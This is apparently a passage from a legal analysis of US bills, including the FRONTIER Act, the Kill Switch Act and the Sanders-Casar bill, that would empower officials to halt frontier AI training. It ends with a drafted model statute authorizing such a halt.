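The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a halt power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any company that has begun training one, so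 a court would almost certainly read "development" to include training.

The risk must be present or impending, and must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must contribute to the harm by helping someone make a weapon, by committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The Secretary could therefore act before an incident occurs, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires one first.

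A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90, and each renewal would require fresh findings. To stop one developer for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, and would have to name the developer and the model each time. Halting companies A to F would take six sets of findings, and a seventh when company G started a run. The orders would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue, which should include its cloud company. Since each order would cover only one developer and its helpers, a court that struck one down would leave the other five in force, and the dispute over universal injunctions would hardly matter.

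The bill would also take power away from the President. Section 8(l) makes the bill the exclusive means by which any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the model order would be unenforceable if it rested in substantial part on that danger, and the President would be in Jackson's weakest category. He could still impose an export control because of foreign espionage or an allocation to meet a real shortage.

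FRONTIER's text may change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

The Sanders-Casar bill would go furthest, because Congress itself would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The major questions doctrine would not block the ban, since it does not limit what Congress may enact. The vague definition would still be a problem in a law that carries up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but Trump's veto remains an obstacle.

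A law that authorized the model order itself could be much shorter. This sentence is invented:

> The President may, for up to 180 days at a time, prohibit any person from using a facility, equipment or computing service in the United States to train an artificial intelligence model with more than 10^27 operations, if the Secretary of Commerce first publishes a finding that such training presents a serious risk of mass casualties or loss of human control.

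"Prohibit" would end the argument over "allocate", and "in the United States" would remove any need for a foreign interest. "Train" covers the conduct that the Kill Switch Act leaves out. The required finding and the time limit would answer most objections about delegation, though a developer could still bring constitutional claims over speech or property. Congress should also let Commerce lower the threshold as training methods improve. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can only raise the threshold, so the Act would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. If the FRONTIER Act were already law, the new sentence should refer expressly to section 8, which bars courts from finding a power to halt development in any provision that doesn't mention that section.
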